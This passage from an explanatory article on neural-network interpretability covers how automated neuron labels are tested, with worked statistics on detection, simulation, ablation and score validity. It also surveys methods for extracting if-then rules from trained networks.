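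LINE needs only the neuron's activations, not the network's weights. Generating images takes up 88% of its computing time. Because it always searches for a higher average activation, it may follow one meaning of a polysemantic neuron and ignore the rest, although the scoreboard records the other concepts it tried. It also depends on good starting concepts, and it failed to find a feature related to graduation clothes because none of the ImageNet classes on its scoreboard led towards it.

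Specialised images are harder still, because the language model has to be able to name the right concepts and the generator has to be able to draw them. For the photographs of skin, Bouanani's team found that the vision-language models from their other experiments produced mostly generic, non-medical labels, so they switched to GPT-5.2. They also had no suitable image generator, so they could test the labels only on existing photographs.

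## How can a neuron's label be tested?

A neuron's label is a hypothesis, which researchers usually test by giving it to a judge, normally a language model, that hasn't seen the neuron's activations. The judge can use the label to pick out passages that activate the neuron (detection), estimate the neuron's activation on each token (simulation) or write new text that should activate it (input synthesis). These tests measure how well the label predicts the neuron's activations. To support a causal claim, researchers need to intervene on the neuron, for example by ablating it, and check that the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts.

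Tigges and colleagues used all of these ideas in their November 2026 study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in which research agents (language models that can run experiments) wrote the descriptions. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes another system of this kind, in which an agent repeatedly proposes competing hypotheses, tests them with control prompts and scores them on several measures.

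Two competing hypotheses for the invented neuron 12 might be "sums ending in 0" and "round numbers in the question". The addition 120 + 60 fits both, but 37 + 43 fits only the first and 120 + 61 fits only the second. Those last two additions are therefore more informative than a long list of examples like 120 + 60.

These are the main results that Tigges and colleagues report for their descriptions:

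| Test | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 95% accuracy in predicting whether a neuron fires in a passage | Random text |
| Simulation | 73% of the damage from ablating a neuron recovered, at high activations | The most damage that could be restored |
| Input synthesis | Neurons fire more strongly on the written text than on any text in the corpus | The strongest activation in 10 billion tokens |

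A fourth evaluation, mode classification, concerns the groups of activations with similar connections that the team calls modes.

### Detection and near misses

In a detection test, the judge reads the label and some passages, and decides whether the neuron is active anywhere in each passage. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open-source tools for this work, points out that this is easier than predicting the neuron's activation at every token. Smaller and faster models can do it reliably, so researchers can test a label on many more texts.

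The result depends heavily on the negatives, which are the passages where the neuron is inactive. Random text makes the test easy because it seldom has anything in common with the passages that activate the neuron. For example, a judge might see 100 additions that activate neuron 12 and 100 random web passages, none of which contains an addition. With the label "sums ending in 0", which covered 80 of the neuron's 120 activations in the earlier counts, the judge would recognise about 67 of the 100 additions and reject all the web passages. With the much vaguer label "additions", it would make no mistakes.

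Now replace the web passages with 100 additions on which the neuron is inactive:

| Label | Accuracy with random web passages | Accuracy with inactive additions |
|---|---|---|
| "Additions" | 100% | 50% |
| "Sums ending in 0" | 83% | 82% |

The inactive additions are near misses, and including them reverses the ranking of the labels. The judge cannot use the label "additions" to distinguish inactive additions from active ones. The more specific label's score barely drops, because only 20 of the 880 inactive additions have a sum ending in 0.

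The 95% detection result therefore shows that the descriptions identify roughly the right kind of text, but not that they are specific enough to separate it from similar text on which the neuron doesn't activate. Near misses test this, but they don't measure how often a label would be wrong in ordinary use, because whoever builds the test chooses how hard the negatives are. Measuring that error rate requires a large random sample.

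### Rare activations and false alarms

The random sample has to be large because many neurons are rarely active. If a neuron fires on 1 passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both active and inactive passages, then in 100,000 passages:

- The neuron is active in 100, and the judge flags 95 of them.
- The neuron is inactive in 99,900, and the judge flags 4,995 of them.
- Of the 5,090 flagged passages, 95 are true hits, or 1.9%.

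In general,

share of flags that are correct = *b* × *h* / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

where *b* is the share of passages on which the neuron is active (the base rate), *h* is the share of active passages that the judge flags and *f* is the share of inactive passages that it flags. With *h* at 95% and *f* at 5%, the base rate makes an enormous difference:

| Base rate | Correct flags |
|---|---|
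| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |

The judge's accuracy is 95% in every row. In the last row, a judge that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

Accuracy also doesn't show how errors divide between misses and false alarms. On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, a judge that misses 10% of the active ones and raises no false alarms is also 95% accurate, and all its flags are correct at any base rate. The 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues report therefore doesn't settle how well their descriptions would work for scanning ordinary text.

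The false-alarm rate has to be below about 0.1% for half the flags to be correct at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. A small test can't establish a rate that low, because a judge that raises no false alarms on 100 random passages could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

The base rate depends on the threshold, because a gated neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence on later layers when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. With a threshold at the 97th percentile, a neuron counts as active on 3% of tokens. A judge with the error rates above would be correct on 37% of the tokens it flagged.

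### Simulating the activations

Simulation is a stricter test of a label because the judge has to predict how strongly the neuron responds as well as where. Bills and colleagues introduced it for language models, scoring each label by the correlation between predicted and real activations. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) applies it to image models. The judge receives a label, such as one about green vegetation and the texture of leaves and grass, and a written caption for each small patch of an image. It then predicts the activation on a scale from 0 to 10. The captions can introduce errors, because the judge can't predict a response to texture if the caption mentions only a lawn.

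Correlation doesn't measure differences in scale, so predictions of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with real activations of 10, 20 and 30. It can also be high for labels that are too broad. In an example from EleutherAI, a simulator that marks the word "stop" in every context can still get a high correlation if the real unit responds to "stop" only in some contexts.

The simulation test of Tigges and colleagues uses the model itself to judge how much the errors matter. They ablate the neuron, which damages the model's performance, and then check how much of the damage the simulated activations undo:

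recovery = damage undone by the simulated activations / damage that could be undone

The denominator is a ceiling, not the whole damage. If an ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and 0.008 of that were restorable, a recovery of 73% would lower the loss by 0.0058, or 58% of the total. (These losses are invented.)

This is a better test than correlation of whether a description captures what matters to the model's behaviour, because an error counts only if it affects that behaviour. But the 73% applies to high activations, so it is little evidence about descriptions of weaker ones. It is also easiest to interpret when compared with a simple baseline, such as inserting the neuron's average strong activation wherever the description fits. If that baseline recovered 60%, the token-by-token predictions would add little.

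The description also supplies only the amount of activation, while the neuron's real output vector sets the direction in which it pushes the residual stream. A description could therefore score well without mentioning the neuron's effect. The automated label for Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron doesn't mention John, but if it predicted the activations correctly, the neuron would still add the right amount of "John" to the residual stream.

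### Writing or finding new inputs

In the input-synthesis test, text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This baseline is demanding because the strongest activation in so much text is already extreme, and a writer with the wrong description would be unlikely to exceed it. However, a writer can fill a passage with everything the description mentions, which ordinary authors rarely do, and a writer who gets several attempts needs only one to exceed the corpus maximum.

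Beating the record shows that the description names something that activates the neuron, but the neuron may respond to other things too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on all cats but is labelled "black cat". New pictures of black cats would activate it strongly, and the test would never reveal that other cats do too. A polysemantic neuron can likewise pass with a label for only one of its meanings.

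New inputs are very good at revealing labels that merely happened to fit the original examples. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, labelled the 64 neurons in one layer of an image classifier by concept induction. They then searched Google Images for each label and recorded how often the neuron was active on the results, compared with the results for all the other labels:

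| Label | Fit to the original images | Active on new images of the label | Active on images of other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross walk | 0.994 | 89% | 29% |
| Building | 0.997 | 89% | 72% |
| Dishcloth, toaster | 0.999 | 16% | 39% |

"Dishcloth, toaster" fitted the original images best, but the neuron was less active on new pictures of dishcloths and toasters than on other pictures.

The team accepted a label if the neuron was active on at least 80% of the label's own images, regardless of its activity on other images. Labels for 20 neurons passed, including "cross walk" and "building", even though the "building" neuron is active on most images of any kind. It was active on 81% of 42 images that the team had held back, compared with 73% of other images, and the difference in activation was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.0995). For "cross walk", the figures were 91% and 29%,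 and the difference was highly significant.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to "building", because a search for "road" also returns pictures that contain buildings. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the same problem in tests that use generated inputs, where the comparison images may contain the concept even though the test counts them as negatives. They suggest either having a model check every input for the concept, or computing an F1 score from precision on generated inputs and recall on existing data.

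### Changing the neuron

A label can predict a neuron's activations perfectly even if the model makes no use of them for the task in question. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested whether it does by swapping activations between prompts. Take a neuron with the label "years" and a model that correctly completes "The year after 2023 is":

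1. Run the model on "The year after 1998 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but give the neuron the recorded activation.
3. Check whether the answer changes from 2024 to 1999, as it should if this neuron carries the year.

They applied this test to some of the best-scoring labels that Bills and colleagues had produced for GPT-2 XL, and found little or no causal effect. The test is strict because it requires a single neuron to represent the whole concept. If 20 neurons each represent part of it, swapping one may change nothing even though all 20 labels are right. Single neurons can also have causal effects in other models. Arora and colleagues changed Llama 3.1 8B's answers to most of their questions about state capitals by turning down one neuron.

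Ablation can test a label only if the label predicts an effect on the model's output, as output-side labels do. For example, if a neuron is labelled as promoting "John", ablating it should make "John" less likely where the neuron is active, without affecting other answers.

A convincing ablation test also needs comparisons with other neurons and other inputs. Suppose ablating neuron 12 cut the model's accuracy on sums ending in 0 from 98% to 80%. That drop would support the neuron's label much less if ablating other equally active neurons had the same effect, or if ablating neuron 12 reduced accuracy as much on sums ending in 7.

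*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examines the claim that a small set of neurons both detects and causes hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. The detection result held up in both models studied and across datasets. But in Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with other inputs to the classifier. When the selection was repeated on resampled data, the chosen neurons were only moderately stable. Other neurons could therefore have served as detectors, so the selection doesn't show that hallucination happens in these neurons in particular.

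The paper proposes five checks as a minimum before anyone claims to have located a behaviour in particular neurons:

- Measure how strongly the chosen neurons correlate with others.
- Repeat the selection on resampled data.
- Compare the ranking of neurons from a classifier that uses few of them with the ranking from one that uses many.
- Compare the intervention with baseline interventions.
- Repeat the evaluation on other datasets.

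### Labels with high scores and high error rates

Huang's team also tested how well the same GPT-2 XL labels predict activity. They counted about 1,700 neurons with a simulation score of at least 0.8 and sampled 300 of them. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence. The team also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the label covered that text.

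On average, the labels had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so the real labels were informative. But many were wrong about obvious cases. A neuron labelled as responding to colour words was active on a sentence about violet and pink but inactive on "magenta", and one labelled "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday".

Among these 300 labels, the F1 score correlated at −0.1 with the original simulation score. The correlation was weak partly because the sample included only labels with simulation scores between 0.8 and 1. The team also counted any activation above zero, which makes the recall figure strict. Even so, a label with a simulation score of 0.95 was no more likely to be reliable than one with a score of 0.8.

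Huang and colleagues explain the mismatch with an example. A neuron is active only on "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001", which has a precision of 0.50. The simulation test used ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. The label can lose marks only if a random text contains "2001". If a share *q* of all texts does, then

chance that the test catches the error = 1 − (1 − *q*)⁵ ≈ 5*q*

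With "2001" in 1 text out of 1,000, the test would miss the mistake 99.5% of the time.

### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this kind of argument into two tests for any score. Both start with a correct label, written as a list marking whether each input fits. The missing-labels test removes half of the fitting inputs at random, which makes the label too narrow. The extra-labels test adds an equal number of inputs that don't fit, which makes the label too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests.

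For a neuron that is active on 100 of 100,000 inputs, the scores work out as follows:

| Score | Correct label | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A label that is too narrow can still have high precision, and one that is too broad can still have high recall. Accuracy barely changes in either case, because nearly all inputs neither activate the neuron nor fit the label.

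The team ran both checks on 18 scores, using real neurons from image and language models as well as idealised ones. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in every version of the checks. Five scores passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the overlap measure used in Network Dissection, and the area under the precision-recall curve. The failures came mostly from rarely active neurons. When a neuron is active on more than 10% of inputs, every score except recall detects a label that is too broad.

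The choice of test inputs matters as much as the formula. Correlation passed the extra-labels test when the inputs were a random sample, but failed it when half of them were the neuron's strongest examples. Bills and colleagues used such a mixture, and Transluce's test relies even more on strong examples. F1 would be no more reliable on such a sample, because the few random inputs would rarely include the cases that a broad label gets wrong.

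Tests with generated images tend to err in the opposite direction, favouring labels that are too narrow. The AUC that Zaigrajew and colleagues used to compare LINE with other methods is one score with this bias. An AUC of 0.97 for "weightlifting" means the neuron nearly always responds more strongly to weightlifting images than to unrelated ones, but the same might be true of most other sports.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on neurons whose function is known, such as those in a classifier's last layer that each stand for one category. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0. Correlation did best at 0.88, compared with 0.72 for accuracy and 0.66 for correlation on a mixture of strongest and random examples. This supports using correlation, though neurons in earlier layers may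 be harder to label than neurons trained to represent one category.

A score must pass these checks, but passing them doesn't make it safe to optimise. Liu and colleagues report final average correlations between 0.39 and 0.66 for NeuronScope, which uses the same correlation to guide its revisions. The program scores each revision on texts it didn't use to write the first draft, but over five rounds, some of the improvement may come from adapting to those texts. Scoring the final labels once on a separate set of texts would show how much.

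### Random networks as a baseline

Even a correct label with a sound score may describe something that the network didn't learn. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights, then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder.

One study compared labels for trained and random versions of models, scoring them mainly by "fuzzing", a variant of detection. A program marks certain tokens in a passage, and a judge decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, and were further apart in the smallest models. Scores were near chance only for a control that replaced each token's vector with fresh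 random noise every time the token appeared.

The labels for the random networks may have been accurate. A random network still receives the same vector every time "Wednesday" appears in its input, and its layers may preserve enough of that vector for a feature to respond only to that word. The label "Wednesday" would then be correct, but the feature would reflect the input text rather than anything the network had learned.

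To look for this difference, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

entropy = −(sum over tokens of *p* × log₂ *p*)

where *p* is a token's share of the feature's total activation. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later features are more abstract. In the random ones, it tended to stay low. Entropy is only a rough measure of abstractness, since the noise control had a high entropy throughout.

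These experiments used sparse-autoencoder features, so the result may differ for neurons. Tigges and colleagues included random directions as baselines in their analysis of modes. Running their description tests on a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with random weights would separately show how much of the 95% detection accuracy depends on anything the model learned.

Some recent work still relies on one average score. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which presents a language model designed to have interpretable neurons, reports a mean classification accuracy of 0.866 over 100 neurons. This is 43% higher than the score for an ordinary model with the same loss, which implies that the ordinary model scored about 0.61. The comparison is more informative than the score alone because both models were tested in the same way. But the new model's design limits how many neurons are active at once, and labels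 for rarely active neurons can be too broad without losing much accuracy, so the test may exaggerate the gap. The researchers found independent support by examining 20 randomly chosen neurons by hand. All 20 had a specific meaning, such as verbs of planning or the moral at the end of a story.

### Using a tested label on new text

Researchers increasingly take labels from public collections and apply them to their own texts. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) uses Transluce's labels to sort the neurons that are active when the model reasons about moral questions. The researchers also grouped similar labels with a clustering algorithm and had a language model write a title for each group. They acknowledge that nobody tested the labels on these moral prompts, or the group titles against any neuron's activations. They therefore use the labels only to classify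 activity and don't claim that any neuron performs moral reasoning.

A label's score applies only to the kind of text used in the test. A project that reuses labels can check them with little effort by running a detection test on a sample of its own prompts, with near misses among the negatives. testingthewaters similarly asks which prompts and documents the results of Tigges and colleagues come from.

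## How are rules extracted from a trained network?

Even a well-tested label describes only one neuron, not how the network combines it with others to reach an answer. Rule extraction tries to express that combination as if-then rules. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) quotes a common definition of the task as producing a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions. Rules can meet this definition without describing anything that happens inside the network.

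### The classical approaches

In 1995, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed a classification that researchers still use:

- Decompositional methods read rules from the network's individual units and weights.
- Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit rules to its inputs and outputs.
- Eclectic methods mix the two, for example by using the weights to find the inputs that matter and then fitting rules to the answers.

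*Rule Extraction using Artificial Neural Networks* (2010) describes the MofN algorithm, a decompositional method from the 1990s that groups a unit's weights by size. For example, a hypothetical unit might be active when 2.1*a* + 1.9*b* + 2.0*c* is greater than 3, where *a*, *b* and *c* are conditions worth 1 if true and 0 if false. All three weights are about 2, so the algorithm replaces the sum with the rule that the unit is active if at least two of the three conditions are true. The rule is exact here because the two smallest weights add up to 3.9 and the largest weight alone is 2.1.

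When the weights are less tidy, a program may have to search through combinations of inputs, and 30 yes-or-no inputs have over a billion combinations. One solution, used in *NeuroRule* (Lu, Setiono and Liu, 2017; first published in 1995), was to remove unneeded connections from a network with one hidden layer before extracting rules. The extracted rules were about as short as those of ordinary rule learners, or shorter.

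Pedagogical methods avoid this search. In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik ran many inputs through a trained network and fitted a decision tree to its outputs. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path through it is a rule. This method works for any type of network, but the tree can't use anything the network computes internally.

### Why rewriting layer by layer scaled badly

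DeepRED, a decompositional method from 2016, extended rule extraction to networks with several hidden layers. It works backwards from the answer:

1. Fit a decision tree that predicts the answer from the last hidden layer, which gives conditions such as "neuron 3 is above 0.5".
2. For each condition, fit another tree that predicts it from the layer below.
3. Substitute the new conditions for the old ones, and repeat until only input features are left.

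The substitution can make the rule set explode. A clause is a group of conditions joined by "and", and a rule set is a list of alternative clauses. Suppose the first tree gives two clauses of three conditions, and each condition takes two clauses of three conditions to describe in the layer below. Every clause then splits into one version for each combination of alternatives:

| Layers rewritten | Clauses | Conditions per clause |
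|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 16 | 9 |
| 2 | 8,192 | 27 |
| 3 | 1.1 trillion | 81 |

A program can delete duplicates and contradictions, but it may have to generate them first. Errors also build up, because each layer's rules only approximate that layer. *ERIC*, which writes logic programs for several layers of an image classifier, lost information as it chained the layers together.

ECLAIRE (2021) avoids the chain by fitting rules from each hidden layer directly to the answer and then rewriting them in terms of the inputs. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) compares ECLAIRE with three other methods on small networks: the later CGXplain, the paper's own NeuroLogic, and C5.0, a decision-tree program used in the pedagogical way. The table gives each method's fidelity, with the average number of clauses in brackets.

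| Data | C5.0 | ECLAIRE | CGXplain | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR puzzle | 53.0% (1) | 91.4% (87) | 92.4% (4) | 90.3% (11) |
| Breast cancer, hormone receptors | 89.3% (22) | 94.7% (48) | 94.7% (6) | 92.7% (6) |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 89.3% (13) | 89.4% (30) | 89.1% (5) | 92.0% (4) |
| Telescope signals | 85.4% (58) | 87.4% (392) | 91.5% (7) | 90.8% (6) |

In the XOR problem, the correct answer depends on whether exactly one of two numbers is above 0.5. C5.0 looks for the single test that best separates the answers, but no test on one number helps, so it stops with one useless rule. The other methods can use hidden layers in which the network has already combined the two numbers.

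The tumour-type results are weaker than they look. Only 8.7% of the patients have the rarer type, so always predicting the common type would be right 91.3% of the time, and all four rule sets were less accurate than that.

On the telescope data, ECLAIRE took 240 seconds and NeuroLogic took 17. Besides speed, readability limits the use of such methods on larger models. Readers can understand a rule about blood test results, but a rule about the brightness of a single pixel would mean nothing to them, even if it were exact. Newer methods therefore often stop at a hidden layer and try to name the units there.

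### Rules built from thresholded neurons

NeSyFOLD does this for image classifiers. It works with filters, the units that a network applies to every patch of an image. Sawant and Krejčí outline the method, which has four steps:

1. Run the network on a set of images and reduce each filter's output to one number per image.
2. Turn the number into 1 if it is above the filter's threshold and 0 if it isn't.
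3. Learn rules from the 0s and 1s with FOLD-SE-M, a program that writes general rules with exceptions.
4. Replace the filter numbers in the rules with labels.

Suppose a network sorts photographs into "bedroom" and "other", and only two of its filters matter. In this invented example, each threshold is the filter's average over the six images (5.03 for A and 2.65 for B):

| Image | A | B | A on | B on | Network's answer |
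|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom 1 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | Bedroom |
| Bedroom 2 | 7.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | Bedroom |
| Bedroom 3 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 | Bedroom |
| Living room 1 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 1 | 1 | Other |
| Living room 2 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 0 | 1 | Other |
| Kitchen | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | Other |

FOLD-SE-M might start with the condition "A is on", which covers all three bedrooms but also a living room. It then looks for an exception that removes the living room without removing any bedroom, and finds "B is on". The finished rule gives the answer "bedroom" if A is on, unless B is on, and matches the network's output on all six images.

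The threshold affects which rules are possible. If A's threshold were 7, the third bedroom would have 0 for both filters, like the kitchen. No rule based on these two columns could distinguish the two images, so fidelity could be at most five out of six.

NeSyFOLD labels a filter by comparing the area where it is active with the outlines of objects, much as Network Dissection does. If filter A is labelled "bed" and filter B "sofa", the rule becomes "the room is a bedroom if there is a bed, unless there is a sofa".

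Now suppose that filter A really responds to pillows, but got the label "bed" because the image collection has no outlines for pillows. Two new photographs reveal the mistake:

| Photograph | A on | B on | Network's answer | Rule applied to the filters | Rule applied as worded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom with a bare mattress | 0 | 0 | Other | Other | Bedroom |
| Garden bench covered in pillows | 1 | 0 | Bedroom | Bedroom | Other |

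The rule still has a fidelity of 100% over all eight images when applied to the filters, but a person who applied it as worded would agree with the network on only six. Changing the label to "giraffe" wouldn't lower the fidelity, because the program never uses the name. High fidelity is therefore no evidence that a rule's labels are correct, so they need to be tested separately. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) describes the same problem in neuro-symbolic models, in which a network supplies yes-or-no conditions to a reasoning program. Such models can predict accurately even when their conditions stand for unrelated concepts.

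NeuroLogic uses thresholds in a language model. Geng's team tested it on a version of DistilBERT, a small model with 66 million parameters, that sorts tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. They use "neuron" for one coordinate of the vector that a layer outputs for a special classification token, so these are not hidden units of an MLP layer. The method chooses each neuron's threshold *t* to give the highest purity for an emotion:

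purity = share of tweets with the emotion that reach *t* + share of other tweets that stay below *t*

A purity of 1 means the neuron gives no information about the emotion, and 2 means it separates the tweets perfectly. The 15 purest neurons for each emotion become predicates. Every on/off pattern of these neurons that occurs among tweets with that emotion becomes a clause, and a decision tree then condenses the list of clauses.

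The average purity rose from about 1.1 in the first layer to 1.8 in the sixth and last. Rules from the first layer classified 38.9% of tweets correctly. Rules from the last layer, with 114 clauses of four to six conditions on average, reached 80.58%, almost the same as the model's 80.59%. These accuracies don't measure fidelity, which is how often the rules agree with the model. Two classifiers that are each right about 80.6% of the time could agree on as few as 61% of tweets if they made their mistakes on different ones.

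The last layer also comes just before the final classification, when the answer is nearly determined. Rules from that layer describe the last step well but explain little of the computation that leads up to it.

The team put the predicates into words by masking one word of a tweet at a time and noting which words switched a clause off when masked. The main rule for sadness depended mostly on words such as "the", "of" and "i" in the first two layers, and on words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression" in the last two. Because masking is an intervention, it shows that these words affect the predicates, but not that the predicates affect the answer. The worded rules detected sadness with an F1 of 0.499, better than the 0.297 of a standard dictionary of emotional words. Even so, the score suggests that the original rules lost much of their accuracy when they were put into words.

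### Rules that predict a neuron's activation

A rule can also use the input to predict when a neuron is active. It then works like a label in logical form, and a program can test it without a language model as judge. This requires a list of meaningful predicates, which is easiest to write for a game.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies a transformer with 25 million parameters that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The model learned only from lists of moves, but earlier studies found that it represents the board internally.

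The team described each position with 320 predicates: whether each of the 64 squares is the player's, the opponent's or empty, which square the last move filled, and which discs it flipped. For each MLP neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the activation by testing at most four predicates. Each path to a high activation is a clause, such as "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine". A neuron with this clause detects that a move to C0 is legal along a diagonal.

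They measured how well each tree fitted its neuron with

*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the tree / squared error of always predicting the neuron's average)

In layer 5, the trees for 913 of the 2,048 neurons had an *R*² above 0.7. A tree with four levels of questions has at most 16 paths, so each of these neurons has a short description. The other neurons may depend on longer combinations or on something that isn't a rule about the board.

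Singh and colleagues then replaced the well-described neurons in several layers with the outputs of their trees, and the model still predicted legal moves accurately. Replacing the same neurons with zero or with their averages sharply reduced its accuracy, so the trees must preserve much of the information the rest of the network uses from these neurons. This test is harder than measuring fidelity for a rule that only has to match the network's final answer.

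In a more specific test, the team chose a square and a pattern that makes it legal, such as a diagonal. They set the neurons whose rules matched that pattern to zero, then compared positions where the diagonal made the move legal with positions where a row or column did. For the 48 squares outside the centre of the board, the results were:

| The move's probability fell below | Matching pattern | Other pattern |
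|---|---|---|
| 10% of its original value | 34.4% of positions | 7.9% |
| 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons clearly contribute to the patterns their rules describe. But in about two-thirds of the matching positions, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that there are other mechanisms they haven't found.

The trees also describe only what activates a neuron. Of the four neurons whose trees best matched "G2 was flipped", two updated the residual stream to represent G2 as belonging to the opponent, and the other two had different functions related to G2.

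Outside games, researchers seldom have a complete list of predicates, but they may have a table of facts about each case. In *A redescription mining framework for post-hoc explaining and relating deep learning models*, Mihelčić, Grubišić and Keber (2025) search for pairs of rules that pick out the same cases, with one rule about neurons and the other about the facts. The strength of a pair is its Jaccard index, the overlap measure from Network Dissection, computed over cases instead of pixels.

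Their example comes from a network that predicts levels of dementia. The first rule requires three neurons in the network's penultimate layer to have activations within certain ranges, such as 0.98 to 1.41 for neuron 23. The second sets ranges for five clinical measures, including a memory test. Both rules hold for 12 patients and at least one holds for 16, so the index is 12/16, or 0.75. Of those 16, eight have early cognitive impairment, seven have late impairment and one has Alzheimer's disease.

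Mihelčić and colleagues conclude that this combination of neurons is mainly involved in detecting cognitive impairment. The overlap is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 7.85 × 10⁻¹³), but the pair shows only an association, and 16 patients are too few to say much about new patients. The index doesn't measure fidelity, because it doesn't compare the rules with the network's answers. The same framework can also pair neurons with target labels, with neurons in another layer or with neurons in a different network.

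### Rules that predict the answers

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, build rules from words that the J-lens finds in the residual stream. They applied the method to versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, that they had trained to classify texts. For a task with two possible answers, it works as follows:

1. At each token of the text, in layers 14 to 23, list the vocabulary words that score highest under the J-lens.
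2. Treat each word as a variable that is on if it appears anywhere in these lists. Leave out the names of the task and its classes.
3. Rank the words by how much more often they are on when the classifier gives one answer than when it gives the other. Keep the top 16.
4. Fit a scorecard that gives each variable a positive or negative weight. The total, plus a constant, decides the answer.

The team also fitted rules of at most five conditions joined by "and" and "or". For comparison, they built scorecards from 16 words that appear in the text. The table gives the fidelity on new texts.

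| Task | Scorecard, J-lens words | Five-condition rule | Scorecard, words in the text | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 98.3% | 98.0% | 92.3% | 50.0% |
| Formality | 95.3% | 94.0% | 78.7% | 51.5% |
| Toxicity | 90.5% | 89.5% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| Film reviews | 89.5% | 83.3% | 69.8% | 52.2% |
| Sentiment | 84.3% | 81.8% | 62.3% | 56.2% |
| Sarcasm | 75.0% | 69.3% | 66.3% | 54.8% |

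The J-lens scorecards average 88.8%, and a single variable alone reaches 76.7%. The classifiers' internal states evidently contain compact information about their answers that a short list of words from the text does not contain.

The names of the variables can mislead, much like the label "bed". On average, the word a variable is named after appeared in the text in only 9.8% of the cases where the variable was on. In "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variable "amazing" is on because the J-lens finds that word at "soooo". This may reflect only emphasis, though a reader might take it as praise.

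Two further results show that fidelity is weak evidence about a classifier's own logic. When Gao and colleagues refitted the weights to the correct answers instead of the classifier's, fidelity barely changed, from 88.8% to 88.7%, so most of the agreement could come from the rule and the classifier both being right. The classifiers' mistakes are more informative. On 281 texts that the classifiers got wrong, the original rules gave the same wrong answer 66.2% of the time, and the refitted rules did so 63.7% of the time.

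Gao and colleagues also trained a much smaller model to predict the 16 variables from the text, so that the rule could run without the classifier. This model got all 16 right for only 18.4% of texts, yet average fidelity rose to 91.1%. The rule matched the classifier's answers better with partly wrong internal states than with the real ones. The team therefore treats matching these answers and recovering the internal states as separate achievements.

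The rules were tested by deleting words and checking whether the classifier's confidence moved in the predicted direction. For each text, the test deleted the words at which the J-lens had found the variable that contributed most to the score. Confidence moved in the predicted direction more often than when the same number of random words were deleted, by 12.45 percentage points on average. In one toxic comment, the J-lens had found the variable "hate" at the words "dark" and "shameless", and deleting them changed the classifier's verdict to non-toxic.

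This shows that the rules help locate important words, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses the "hate" variable. The deletion also switched off three other variables and would affect any classifier that relied on those two words. Gao and colleagues say that the test doesn't isolate the causal effect of a single variable.

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) presents a purely pedagogical method, which uses only the network's inputs and answers, unlike the method of the same name by Lu and colleagues. Its predicates compare input features with constants, as in "age is above 60", or with each other. An evolutionary program starts with 100 rule sets, keeps those that best match the network's answers, and recombines and alters them for 200 generations. A second version also rewards rule sets with fewer conditions.

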